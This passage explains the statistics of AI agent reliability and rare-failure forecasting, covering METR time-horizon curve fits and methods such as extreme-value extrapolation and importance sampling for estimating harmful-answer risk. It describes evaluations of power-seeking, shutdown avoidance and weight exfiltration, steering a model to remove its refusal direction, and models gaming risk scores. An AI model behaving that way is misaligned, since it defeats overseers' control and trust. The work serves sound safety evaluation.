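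Like the Weibull, the logistic curve is a power law for short tasks, with a probability of failure proportional to t^β. If the two curves have the same median and the same slope at the median, then β = 2 × ln(2) × k, or about 1.39k, so the probability of failure always falls faster under the logistic curve as short tasks get shorter. With k = 0.6, β is 0.83, and making a short task ten times shorter divides the probability of failure by 4 under the Weibull and by 6.8 under the logistic curve.

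The table applies the formulas to an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

| Required success rate | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Weibull (k = 0.6) | Logistic (β = 0.83) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 h 52 min | 1 h 49 min | 2 h 16 min |
| 90% | 1 h 49 min | 31 min | 51 min |
| 99% | 10 min | 37 seconds | 3 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1 minute | 0.8 seconds | 11 seconds |

The Weibull and logistic time horizons differ by a quarter at an 80% success rate, by a factor of nearly five at 99%, and by a factor of thirteen at 99.9%.

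The choice of curve also matters for forecasts. METR estimates that the 50% horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. It doesn't report 99% horizons but expects them to follow a similar trend (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). If so, once agents reach a 50% horizon of 12 hours, they would reach a 99% horizon of 12 hours about 2.2 years later under the constant hazard rate, 2.9 years later under the logistic curve, and 3.7 years later under the Weibull.

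### What Hamilton found

Hamilton's estimate of k was below 1 for every model. It was mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, and about 0.37 for the people who attempted the same tasks. More capable models had a longer scale λ, but he saw no clear relationship between capability and k. Even the range from 0.6 to 0.9 makes a large difference to the 99% horizon. With a 12-hour median, that horizon is 37 seconds if k is 0.6 and 6.5 minutes if k is 0.9.

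These results led Ord to withdraw the constant hazard rate as a default assumption in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a constant hazard rate is the special case of a Weibull with k = 1, and the full Weibull always fits at least as well.

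Hamilton could not show that the Weibull was better than METR's logistic curve. By the Bayesian information criterion, the Weibull fit better for seven models and the logistic for seven others, and a combined analysis slightly favoured the logistic. Ord still slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data. He puts the Weibull's 99% horizon at a twentieth of the logistic's and concludes that nobody knows which curve is right. His factor of twenty is larger than the factor of five in the table because he compares curves fitted separately to the data, which can differ in slope around the median as well as in the tail.

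Human results are a good reason to distrust the Weibull's extrapolation to high success rates for AI agents. On METR's tasks, people had a success rate of about 50% at 1.5 hours. Combined with k = 0.37, this gives an absurd 99% horizon of 0.06 seconds, which would mean that skilled professionals fail more than 1% of tasks that take a tenth of a second. The horizon may be so short partly because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, as Kwa writes in a January 2026 note for METR, and such failures lower the estimated k. But they could also affect the AI results, for example when a scoring program is faulty.

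The low values of k do not rule out Ord's original mechanism either. He noted in 2025 that mixing easy and hard tasks lowers the apparent k, and the tasks in METR's data vary widely in difficulty. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at about a third, and has mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would succeed six times out of six on only 1.6% of them.

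If each task has a constant failure rate, and these rates follow an exponential distribution across tasks, the average success curve is exactly METR's logistic, 1/(1 + t/h), with β = 1. With a 12-hour median, the 99% horizon is then 7 minutes. A Weibull with the same median and slope has k = 0.72 and gives a horizon of 2 minutes. In this case, an analyst who fitted the Weibull to the middle of the curve would underestimate the agent's reliability on short tasks.

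### How failures on easy tasks distort the curve

In March 2026 METR published *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a research note by Alex Barry, after a mistake was discovered in METR's fits. Until 3 March, METR's program included a penalty that pulled each model's slope β towards zero, which made the curves too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

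Barry then looked for other choices that could affect the results and found that a few failures on very easy tasks matter a great deal. If a curve gives an agent a 99.9% chance of success and the agent fails, the log-likelihood falls by 6.9. A failure on a task with a 50% chance lowers it by only 0.69. One failure on the easier task therefore lowers the log-likelihood as much as ten on the harder one, and the fitting program makes the whole curve shallower to reduce that penalty. A shallower curve extends further to the right, where METR has no tasks over 30 hours to constrain it, and the 50% horizon rises.

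Barry changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counted as a success. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. Extended to 99%, the curve fitted to the real data gives a horizon of about 20 seconds, and the curve fitted to the altered data gives four or five minutes. The real curve is fitted partly to failures that may have little to do with the length of the task, and its 99% horizon depends heavily on them.

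Barry tried several ways to make the fit less sensitive to such failures. One is a reliability ceiling, which multiplies the logistic curve by 0.995 so that an agent always has at least a 0.5% chance of failure. He based the figure on research on human error, which finds that people fail at trivial tasks about once in 100 to 200 attempts, but he says he did not consider the exact value carefully. The exact value hardly affects the 50% horizon, but it has a large effect on the 99% horizon. For the logistic curve in the table, a ceiling of 0.995 shortens the 99% horizon from about 3 minutes to 75 seconds, and a ceiling of 0.99 makes it zero. An analyst therefore has to know the failure rate on trivial tasks to within a fraction of a percentage point to estimate the 99% horizon reliably.

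Other alternatives included the Weibull, the Cauchy (which has much thicker tails), fits that minimise squared error, and smooth curves with no fixed formula. The choice of method mattered most for Opus 4.6, because it was closest to the limit of the task suite. Across reasonable methods, its 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Most methods gave a shorter 50% horizon than METR's standard method, though still within that method's wide confidence interval.

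The choice of tasks matters at least as much. Without the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on five public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and Barry thinks the drop shows how much a few tasks can change the result.

### One slope for every model

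METR's standard method estimates a separate slope β for each model. Barry tested a single slope shared by all models. This makes the logistic curve a kind of fixed-shape model, because β is estimated from the data on all models and only the horizon h differs between them.

He compared the methods by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, fitting each model's curve to its other results, and predicting how the model would do on the missing family. The shared slope predicted best by both of his measures, squared error and likelihood. Predictions improved as he pulled the individual slopes more strongly towards their average, so the differences between separately fitted slopes apparently reflect noise more than real differences between models. The Weibull and most of the other logistic fits predicted about equally well.

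Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison on 26 models with twelve measures of predictive accuracy, and the shared slope did better than separate slopes on eleven of them. This gives some support for borrowing a shape from earlier models, as the engineers did with redesigned parts. With a shared slope, every model's 99% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so a new model needs only enough runs to estimate h.

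But good predictions overall do not show that the shared shape is right in the tail. For a 3-minute task, the logistic curve in the earlier table gives a failure rate of 1.0% and the Weibull 2.5%. If the Weibull is right, using the logistic curve raises the expected squared error on such a task by 0.0002, compared with an average squared error of about 0.07 over the whole data set. A method can therefore have the lowest average error across all tasks even if its failure rates on easy tasks are wrong by a factor of two or three.

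Combining models doesn't solve this problem, because they all attempt the same tasks. If a short task has a faulty scoring program, 26 models can fail it because of that one fault. The models also have very different horizons. A 3-minute task is near the middle of the curve for GPT-4 but far into the tail for Opus 4.6, and most failures at that length come from models for which the task is difficult.

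Nguyen and Fithian replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible function, the same for every model, that converts human time into difficulty for an AI. This predicted held-out results better than a straight line did. The function was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for the models than a 2-minute one. Where the function is flat, a small change in the success rate moves the horizon a long way. If a model's success rate is close to 99% for all tasks in that range, an error of half a percentage point could put its 99% horizon at either 2 or 30 minutes.

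Errors in the task lengths also flatten the curve. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of 3 of the true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of 4. When an agent fails a hard task that was mislabelled as short, it looks like a failure on an easy task. To correct for this, he added more random errors to the lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to what they would be with no errors. He regards the results as very uncertain.

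The table gives his corrected 50% and 80% horizons for Opus 4.6. The last column, which METR did not calculate, gives the 99% horizon found by extending the curve through each pair of figures.

| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Implied 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 71 seconds |
| Logistic with 0.995 ceiling | 7 h 4 min | 1 h 25 min | 60 seconds |
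| Logistic, shared slope | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 30 min | 2 minutes |
| Weibull | 6 h 49 min | 1 h 14 min | 41 seconds |

The 50% horizons agree to within 15% and the 80% horizons to within 22%, but the longest 99% horizon is nearly three times the shortest. Without the correction for errors in task length, the 99% horizons differ much more, ranging from about 8 seconds with the Weibull to about 2 minutes with the shared slope.

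### A typical task or a random one

Even the 80% horizon is disputed. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, claimed that METR's 80% horizons were roughly ten times too long. The post used a model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. In the fitted model, a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as difficult for an AI as an average task 4.7 times longer.

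An 80% horizon can mean two things. A typical horizon is the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for that length. A marginal horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time on a randomly chosen task of that length. Suppose one-hour tasks are split equally into easy, average and hard ones, and an agent succeeds 99%, 90% and 50% of the time on them, respectively. Its success rate on a random one-hour task is about 80%, lower than its 90% on an average one. The hard tasks lower the overall rate more than the easy ones raise it, because success on the easy ones can't exceed 100%. The marginal horizon is therefore shorter than the typical one. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the post estimated a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, while METR had reported about 15 minutes.

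The post argued that the marginal horizon is the useful one and that METR had calculated something close to the typical one. METR's side agreed with the first claim but rejected the second. METR fits its curve to all attempts at tasks of a given length, including hard ones, so differences in difficulty already make the curve shallower and the 80% horizon shorter. For the newest model at the time, the post gave a typical horizon of around 110 minutes and a marginal horizon of 5 minutes, while METR's figure was 42 minutes. The author conceded that METR's method does not calculate the typical horizon, but doubted that it calculates the marginal one.

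A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and also calculated marginal horizons. For recent leading models, his 80% horizons were about twice as long as METR's, while the post's were many times shorter. He thought the difference came from tasks whose lengths were estimated rather than measured. The post's model counts errors in those estimates as real differences in difficulty, which makes the marginal horizon too short, whereas he kept those tasks separate. The problem is worst for long tasks, because METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks that take 8 hours or more.

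The objection to METR's method was therefore mostly mistaken, but the 80% horizon remains poorly known. Two reasonable models of the same data give estimates of about an eighth of METR's figure and twice that figure. The post's author acknowledged that without more data on how long the tasks take humans, estimates of the 80% horizon depend mainly on the analyst's prior assumptions.

At 99%, the difference between typical and random tasks matters even more. If an agent always fails at 2% of one-minute tasks, its success rate on random one-minute tasks is at most 98%, however reliable it is on the rest. Someone who wants an agent to do one routine task thousands of times can ignore both horizons and measure the failure rate by repeating that task, using the number of failures to calculate exact bounds.

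### The data that would settle it

To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need many more easy tasks. In his January 2026 note, Kwa suggests about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of lengths. This matches the exact bound that assumes no statistical model, which requires 299 successes without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. METR's current suite has 66 very short tasks. An AI that succeeded at all 66 could still have a failure rate as high as 4.4% at the same confidence level.

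Telling the Weibull from the logistic curve takes more tasks. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, the curves in the first table give failure rates on 37-second tasks of 1.0% for the Weibull and 0.28% for the logistic. In 1,000 such tasks, the expected number of failures is about ten under the Weibull and three under the logistic. An evaluator who chose the Weibull whenever there were six or more failures would be wrong about 7% of the time, whichever curve was correct. Testing the curves at lower failure rates takes many more tasks. For rates around 0.01%, Hamilton puts the number above 10,000 to 20,000.

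The tasks have to be different from one another, because repeated attempts at one task tend to succeed or fail together. The runs would be cheap, since a person could do 1,000 tasks of 37 seconds in about ten hours. Most of the cost would be in designing tasks that are varied, realistic and correctly scored.

Correct scoring is probably the hardest requirement to meet. If just five of the 1,000 tasks were impossible because of a mistake, the expected number of failures under the logistic curve would rise from three to eight, and the evaluator would usually choose the Weibull. Broken tasks would also distort direct estimates of the horizon. Kwa points out that if they limited every model to 98% success, METR would estimate every 99% horizon as zero. Evaluators would have to read the record of each failure and decide whether the agent or the task caused it.

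METR's more recent work has mainly addressed long tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's next major update, published in November 2026. It adds tasks that are more open-ended and would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR needed longer tasks because it considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with the earlier suite. The longer tasks help estimate the 50% horizon of the strongest models, but a model's failure rate on one-minute tasks can only be measured on one-minute tasks. Hamilton adds that even a large set of easy tasks might not reveal how agents fail on long ones, because short and long tasks can differ in kind as well as in length.

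## Forecasting the worst query in a large deployment from a small test

A safety test of a language model usually contains hundreds or thousands of queries, while a widely used model answers billions a day. If one query in a million leads to a harmful answer, a test of 1,000 queries will almost certainly find none, but a billion queries will produce about a thousand. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast the worst query in a large deployment from a test in which nothing went wrong. Most of them work at Anthropic.

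When a test produces no harmful answers, an exact bound treats all the harmless answers alike. Jones and colleagues get more information from each query by measuring its elicitation probability, the probability that the model's answer to that query shows the behaviour. A model may refuse one query every time and another 9,999 times in 10,000. The elicitation probabilities are 0 and 0.0001, but a single answer to each query would almost never reveal the difference.

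Sampling thousands of answers to every query takes a lot of compute, but an evaluator can calculate the probability of a particular sentence without sampling, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, Jones and colleagues wrote a sentence that reveals one piece of information about making or handling it, then calculated the probability of that sentence as the answer to each query. This probability is only a proxy for the risk, because the model could output the same information in other words.

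### From probabilities to a straight line

Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into an elicitation score:

ψ = -log(-log p), with natural logarithms.

A probability of one in a million has a score of -2.6, 1% has a score of -1.5, and 50% has a score of 0.37. The score rises without limit as the probability approaches 1, so any forecast score converts back to a valid probability.

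Let S(ψ) be the share of queries with a score above ψ. The main assumption is that, for high scores, the logarithm of this share falls in a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.

They fit the line by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one query in n exceeds is the one with S(ψ) = 1/n, so

Q(n) = -(log n + b)/a.

Q(n) is the forecast for the worst of n queries. The worst query's actual score depends on chance, so even a perfect line would not predict it exactly.

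In an invented test of 1,000 queries, the highest elicitation probability is 1 in 1,000 and the tenth highest is 1 in 50,000. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the eight scores in between lie exactly on the line joining these two.

1. The probabilities convert to scores of -1.933 and -2.381.
2. About one query in 1,000 reaches the higher score and one in 100 reaches the lower. The score therefore rises by 0.449 each time queries become ten times rarer.
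3. A deployment of a million queries is three factors of ten larger than the test, so the forecast score is -1.933 + 3 × 0.449 = -0.586.
4. Converting back gives p = exp(-exp(0.586)), or about 17%.

In the test, the most dangerous query produced the harmful sentence once in 1,000 answers. The forecast is that the most dangerous of a million queries would produce it about once in six answers.

The same line also forecasts the behaviour frequency, which is the share of queries with an elicitation probability above some threshold. In the example, about one query in 130 million would have a probability above 50%. The line forecasts the aggregate risk too, which is the chance of at least one harmful answer if the model answers each query once. This is only about 0.2% for the 1,000 test queries. A million queries would produce about seven harmful answers on average, so at least one is almost certain,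 even though the worst single query usually gets a harmless answer.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 100,000 queries about each substance, written by a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that does not refuse requests. They divided these into small tests of 100 to 1,000 queries and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, so the longest extrapolation was 900-fold. They then compared the forecasts with the actual worst query for four Anthropic models. For aggregate risk, they simulated deployments of up to 500,000 queries by drawing repeatedly from the same 100,000. They expect the method to work for billions of queries, but have not tested it at that scale.

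They also studied misaligned actions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, and asked multiple-choice questions in which one answer was to seek power, avoid being shut down, or move the model's own weights elsewhere. Here each system prompt takes the place of a query, and the elicitation probability is the chance that the model chooses the misaligned answer.

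The baseline was a log-normal model, which fits a bell curve to all the scores in the test and extrapolates from it. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst query, dangerous substances | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, dangerous substances | 0.8 | 3.7 |
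| Aggregate risk, dangerous substances | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst system prompt, misaligned actions | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned actions | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The straight line's advantage depends on the size of the test. In forecasts for 10,000 queries, the two methods did about equally well with 100 test queries (errors of 2.15 and 2.10), but with 1,000 the straight line's error fell to 1.29, while the log-normal's was 2.03. The ten highest of 100 scores are the top tenth of the distribution, which may be too far from the extreme tail to show how the tail behaves.

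An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, yet Jones and colleagues report that 72% of worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must be off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of those errors may be harmless, because the probability of one exact sentence is often tiny. Forecasting 1 in a trillion when the truth is 1 in 100 million is an error of four orders of magnitude, but the query is not very dangerous in either case.

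The results were better in a smaller experiment that did not rely on a fixed sentence. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted how many contained a keyword for the dangerous information. The forecast for the worst query was off by 0.17 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 0.47 for assuming that deployment would be no worse than the test. When the worst test query produced a keyword less than 50% of the time and the worst deployment query did so more than 50% of the time, the forecast was also above 50% in three cases out of four.

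Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates. The straight-line forecast underestimated the worst query about dangerous substances 34% of the time, and the log-normal forecast did so 72% of the time. An unbiased method would underestimate about half the time, so the straight-line forecast tends to overestimate.

### Three families of maxima

The case for a straight line comes from extreme-value theory. The Fisher-Tippett-Gnedenko theorem concerns the largest of n independent draws from the same distribution, rescaled as n grows so that it neither diverges to infinity nor shrinks to a point. If this rescaled maximum converges to a limiting distribution, the limit belongs to one of three families: Gumbel, Fréchet or Weibull. The weakest-link argument applies the same result to minima, so the Weibull family for maxima is a mirror image of the Weibull used for event times.

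A single formula covers the same three cases for values above a high threshold u. For most common distributions, the amount by which a value exceeds u approximately follows the generalised Pareto distribution:

P(X > u + x, given X > u) = (1 + ξx/σ)^(-1/ξ).

The scale σ sets the unit, and the tail index ξ determines the tail's shape. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law, so extreme values are relatively common, and the maxima follow a Fréchet distribution. If ξ is negative, the tail ends at x = -σ/ξ, where the formula reaches zero, and the maxima follow a Weibull distribution. As ξ approaches zero, the formula becomes exp(-x/σ), an exponential tail whose maxima follow a Gumbel distribution.

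The logarithm of an exponential tail is a straight line with slope -1/σ, so fitting a straight line to the highest scores assumes ξ is zero and estimates only the scale σ. A fixed-shape Weibull model similarly assumes k and estimates only λ.

Jones and colleagues give two reasons for choosing zero. The first is that many distributions, including the normal and the lognormal, have Gumbel maxima. The second is an analogy with training, in which the logarithm of a model's error falls steadily as the logarithm of computing power rises. Searching through more queries for a high elicitation probability is also a kind of optimisation, so the worst query's score might improve in the same way. This is a reason to try a straight line, but it does not establish that the tail is exponential.

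Scores whose maxima follow a Gumbel distribution do not necessarily follow a straight line over the range of the forecast. Suppose the scores are normally distributed. A line through the scores exceeded by one query in 100 and one in 1,000, extended to one in a million, gives a score that only one query in 27 million exceeds. The forecast would be too high because the normal tail curves downwards. The log-normal baseline assumes this normal tail, and it often underestimates, which suggests that the real scores had a heavier tail.

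### What a small change in the tail index does

The invented test can show how much depends on setting ξ to zero. Each row of the table uses a generalised Pareto tail that passes through the same two test results, 1 in 1,000 for the highest query and 1 in 50,000 for the tenth. If R is how many times rarer a query is than the tenth-highest one in the test, the score rises above that query's score by

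0.449 × (R^ξ - 1)/(10^ξ - 1).

For the worst of a million queries, R is 10,000. With ξ = 0, the fraction becomes the number of factors of ten in R, which is 4.

| Tail index ξ | Worst of 10,000 queries | Worst of a million | Limit for any number of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| -0.2 | 0.5% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| -0.1 | 0.8% | 5.4% | 29% |
| 0 | 1.2% | 17% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 2.0% | 45% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 3.4% | 83% | 100% |

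When a deployment has a thousand times as many queries as the test, changing ξ from -0.1 to 0.1 raises the forecast for the worst query from 5% to 45%. With ξ = -0.2, the worst query rarely produces the harmful sentence, while with ξ = 0.2 it usually does. Setting ξ to -0.2 also implies that no query of this kind can produce the sentence more than 4% of the time, which a test of 1,000 queries could hardly justify.

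The test is almost no help in choosing between these rows. Halfway between the two fitted points, the elicitation probability is 1 in 4,600 if ξ is -0.2, 1 in 5,700 if it is zero, and 1 in 7,100 if it is 0.2. Ordinary variation between queries would hide such small differences. The maximum likelihood estimate of ξ from the r highest values has a standard error of approximately (1 + ξ)/√r, which is 0.32 for ten values if the true ξ is zero. Reducing it to 0.05 would take the 400 highest values. If only the top 1% of queries belong to the tail, the test would need 40,000 queries.

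### Uncertainty in the line itself

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a line through ten points is sensitive to which queries are in the test, and they list uncertainty estimates as future work. If the tail is exponential, the nine gaps between the ten highest scores, each multiplied by its rank, are independent exponential variables with mean σ. The chi-square method for fixed-shape models then applies, with 18 degrees of freedom, and gives a 95% interval for σ of 0.57 to 2.19 times the estimate. In the invented test, this puts the forecast for the worst of a million queries anywhere from 4% to 70%, even if the tail is exactly exponential and exactly one query in 1,000 exceeds the highest test score.

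Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* why the forecasts tend to be too high. The highest of 1,000 scores is plotted as the score that one query in 1,001 exceeds, but its true rarity, averaged on a logarithmic scale, is about one in 1,800. On average, the highest scores are therefore plotted as more common than they are, so the fitted score rises too fast as queries become rarer. In one of their settings, with 44 test queries and 891 in deployment, the average forecast for an exponential tail is as high as the expected worst score from 2.7 times as many deployment queries. They derive corrections that remove this bias but not the random error.

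The bias towards caution can't be relied on as a safety margin. Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the method on messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of real messages to ChatGPT. The elicitation probability was the chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast for the worst message was too low. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60, even though the deployment was only eight times larger than the test.

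The difference may arise because Jones and colleagues generated all the queries about a substance from one set of instructions, whereas real users send many kinds of message. A small test can miss a rare and much more dangerous kind, just as the ten attack runs could miss a hidden shortcut. The ten highest test scores then come only from ordinary messages, so the forecast can be too low even if those scores fit a line well. Jones and colleagues warn that a test may be too small to capture the extreme tail. A heavier tail among the ordinary messages would also make the forecasts too low, and telling the two explanations apart would require more messages.

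Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead of the forecasting method. They fine-tune it on many sets of queries, penalising the difference between the forecast from a small part of each set and the actual worst queries in the rest. In a game where users try to extract a password, this cut the average squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. On WildChat, a version designed to change the model as little as possible cut the error by a factor of about 3. The training needs large sets of scored queries, so it does not help an evaluator who can run only one small test. They warn that a model may learn to lower its risk scores without becoming safer.

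These forecasts all assume that users will keep sending the same kinds of query. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in what users send, and they note that attackers adapt to the model. They suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release, and updating the forecast while the model is in use. Updating would catch gradual changes, but a new attack could spread within a day, before the forecast is updated.

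### When counting is better

Extreme-value methods can also need more samples than counting. *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities Under Varying Distributional Assumptions* (Ahn, Juneja and colleagues, Winter Simulation Conference, 2025) compares how many samples each method needs to estimate a small probability p to within 10%, with 95% confidence. Counting how often the event occurs takes roughly 480/p samples, or 480 million for a probability of one in a million.

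They compared this with fitting a generalised Pareto distribution whose tail index is unknown. On data from such a distribution with ξ = 0.5, counting needed fewer samples for all probabilities down to about one in a million. They note that researchers often use extreme-value methods for probabilities between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, well within the range where counting did better. They also describe a test on a second power-law-like distribution, without showing the results. Even a billion samples did not bring the extreme-value estimate within 10% of a probability of about one in a million at any threshold they tried.

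The finding covers heavy tails (those with a positive ξ) and one way of estimating the index, so it does not cover the straight-line method, which assumes that ξ is zero. When Ahn and colleagues assume that the whole distribution is exponential, their formula requires only about 150,000 samples to estimate a probability of one in a million. The assumption reduces the number of samples needed, but the estimate can be far off if the assumption is wrong. In one of their examples, a normal distribution and a generalised Pareto distribution fitted to the same data gave tail probabilities that differed by a factor of about 1,000.

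Their standard of accuracy is also much stricter than a safety forecast needs. An evaluator who wants to know whether a behaviour affects one query in 10,000 or one in a million can tolerate an error of 10%, or even 100%. Counting also works only if the test is large enough to include the event. With 1,000 queries and no harmful answers, it gives an upper bound of 0.3%, which cannot distinguish those two frequencies. The comparison is most useful to an evaluator who can afford millions of queries, and that evaluator should count the events directly instead of fitting a curve to a small sample.

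### Predicting 70% of the queries from the other 30%

The forecasts also need good elicitation probabilities, and a fixed sentence is a crude way to get them. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) instead estimate the probability that a model gives any harmful answer to a query, as judged by another model. They sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correct for the difference. They then tested whether the estimates for some queries predict the risk from others.

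They started with 309 harmful requests and had the language model Grok-3 reword each one 25 times, which gave 7,725 queries. A random 30% served as the test and the other 70% as the deployment. From the test they took F(τ), the share of queries with an estimated risk of at most τ. If n new queries are independent draws from the same distribution, the chance that at least one has a risk above τ is

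1 - F(τ)^n.

For example, if 1% of test queries have a risk above 10%, the chance that at least one of 100 new queries exceeds that level is 1 - 0.99^100, or about 63%. Angell and colleagues report that such predictions closely matched the results on deployment queries at different risk thresholds.

This was easier than forecasting a much larger deployment, because the deployment set was only 2.3 times the size of the test set and its queries were mostly rewordings of requests that were also in the test. If the split was random across all 7,725 queries, the chance that none of a request's 25 rewordings landed in the test is 0.7^25, or about 1 in 7,500. The result therefore provides little evidence about requests on new subjects. Rewording can still change the estimated risk greatly. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate was about one in a million in the original wording and 19%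 in the most harmful rewording.

Angell and colleagues used the observed distribution directly, without assuming a tail index. This avoids errors from a wrong index, but the method can't predict risks above the highest one in the test. For any τ above that risk, F(τ) is 1, so the predicted chance of a query exceeding τ is zero, however large the deployment. They suggest combining their risk estimates with the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues, which would extend the predictions beyond the test but require an assumption about the tail.

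## Making rare failures common and correcting for it

Forecasting the worst query in a deployment starts with the risk r of each test query, the probability that the model answers it harmfully. Plain sampling needs many samples to measure a small risk. The share of harmful answers among n samples has a relative standard error of √((1 - r)/(nr)), so reducing this error to 30% takes about eleven harmful answers, however rare they are. If r is 1 in 10,000, that means about 111,000 samples for one query.

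Importance sampling draws harmful answers from a model altered to give them often. The evaluator then weights each answer by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the altered one. This method assumes that the altered model fails in the same ways as the real one, instead of making an assumption about a curve.

### The weighted estimate

Let p(x) be the probability that the real model gives the answer x, and q(x) the probability that the altered model gives it. Both are products of the probabilities that the models assign to each token, so the evaluator can calculate them exactly. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. From n answers sampled from the altered model, the estimate is

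r̂ = (1/n) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

It is unbiased because q(x) cancels in the average over all the answers that the altered model can give:

E[r̂] = Σ q(x) × h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

= Σ p(x) × h(x) = r.

This only works if the altered model has some chance of giving every harmful answer that the real model can give.

Suppose the risk is 1 in 10,000 and the altered model answers harmfully 20% of the time. In the ideal case, every harmful answer has the same weight, 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. A sample of 500 answers then contains about 100 harmful ones, and the relative error is 9%. Plain sampling would need 1.25 million answers to get the same error. In practice the weights vary, and the more they vary, the larger the error. In this example it reaches 30% when the variance of the harmful answers' weights is about eight times the square of their mean.

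A bigger danger is a kind of harmful answer that the altered model seldom gives. Suppose the real risk is 1 in 10,000 and such answers make up nine tenths of it, but the altered model gives one only once in 100,000 samples. In 99.5% of evaluations with 500 samples, none appears and the estimate is about 1 in 100,000, ten times too low. In the other 0.5%, a single answer with a weight of 9 raises the estimate to 1.8%, which is 180 times too high. The average over many evaluations is correct, but an evaluator who does only one will almost certainly underestimate the risk and will be unable to tell from the observed weights.

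### How Angell and colleagues tested it

Angell and colleagues made their altered models by activation steering, which changes the numbers passed between a network's layers. They compared these numbers for harmful and harmless requests, found a direction associated with refusing, and partly removed it. Stronger steering makes harmful answers more common but less like the real model's, so the weights that correct for the steering vary more.

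They kept the altered model close to the real one by mixing in some of the real model's probabilities at each token and switching back to the real model after a set number of tokens. Tokens after the switch have the same probability under both models, so they don't affect the weight. To choose the steering strength, the mixing share and the switching point, they sampled from many versions of the altered model and picked the settings that best reproduced the harmful answers, weighted by their probability under the real model. They chose these settings using 10% of the queries and applied them to all the queries.

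The main test used 313 harmful requests and five open-weight models, with 10,000 plain samples per request as a reference. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most likely next token, but 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples. For Phi-4, the figures were 1% and 27%.

Estimates from 1,000 weighted samples mostly agreed with the reference. Angell and colleagues claim that their method matches plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and can estimate risks of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

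The reference is too imprecise to confirm the claim about 1 in 10,000. At that risk, 10,000 plain samples contain one harmful answer on average, and 37% of the time they contain none. If they contain one, the exact 95% interval for the risk is about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The comparison also excludes requests with no harmful answers in the reference samples. A request with a risk of 1 in 100,000 would therefore be included only about 10% of the time, and its reference figure would then be at least ten times too high. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that the reference is less reliable at very low risks.

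Their experiment with reworded requests provides a more independent check. For each of 100 requests, they took the rewording with the highest estimated risk and drew 100 plain samples. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% in the original wording to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4. The estimates can therefore identify dangerous wordings, at least when the risk is around 1% or more. Much lower estimates are harder to trust. Phi-4's estimated risk on one request was 5 in a trillion, which is too small to check by sampling and would be far too low if the steered model missed one kind of harmful answer.

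They also estimated how often two models flatter users or make up facts, using 20 questions for each behaviour. Weighted sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer behaviour.

### Extrapolating between two models

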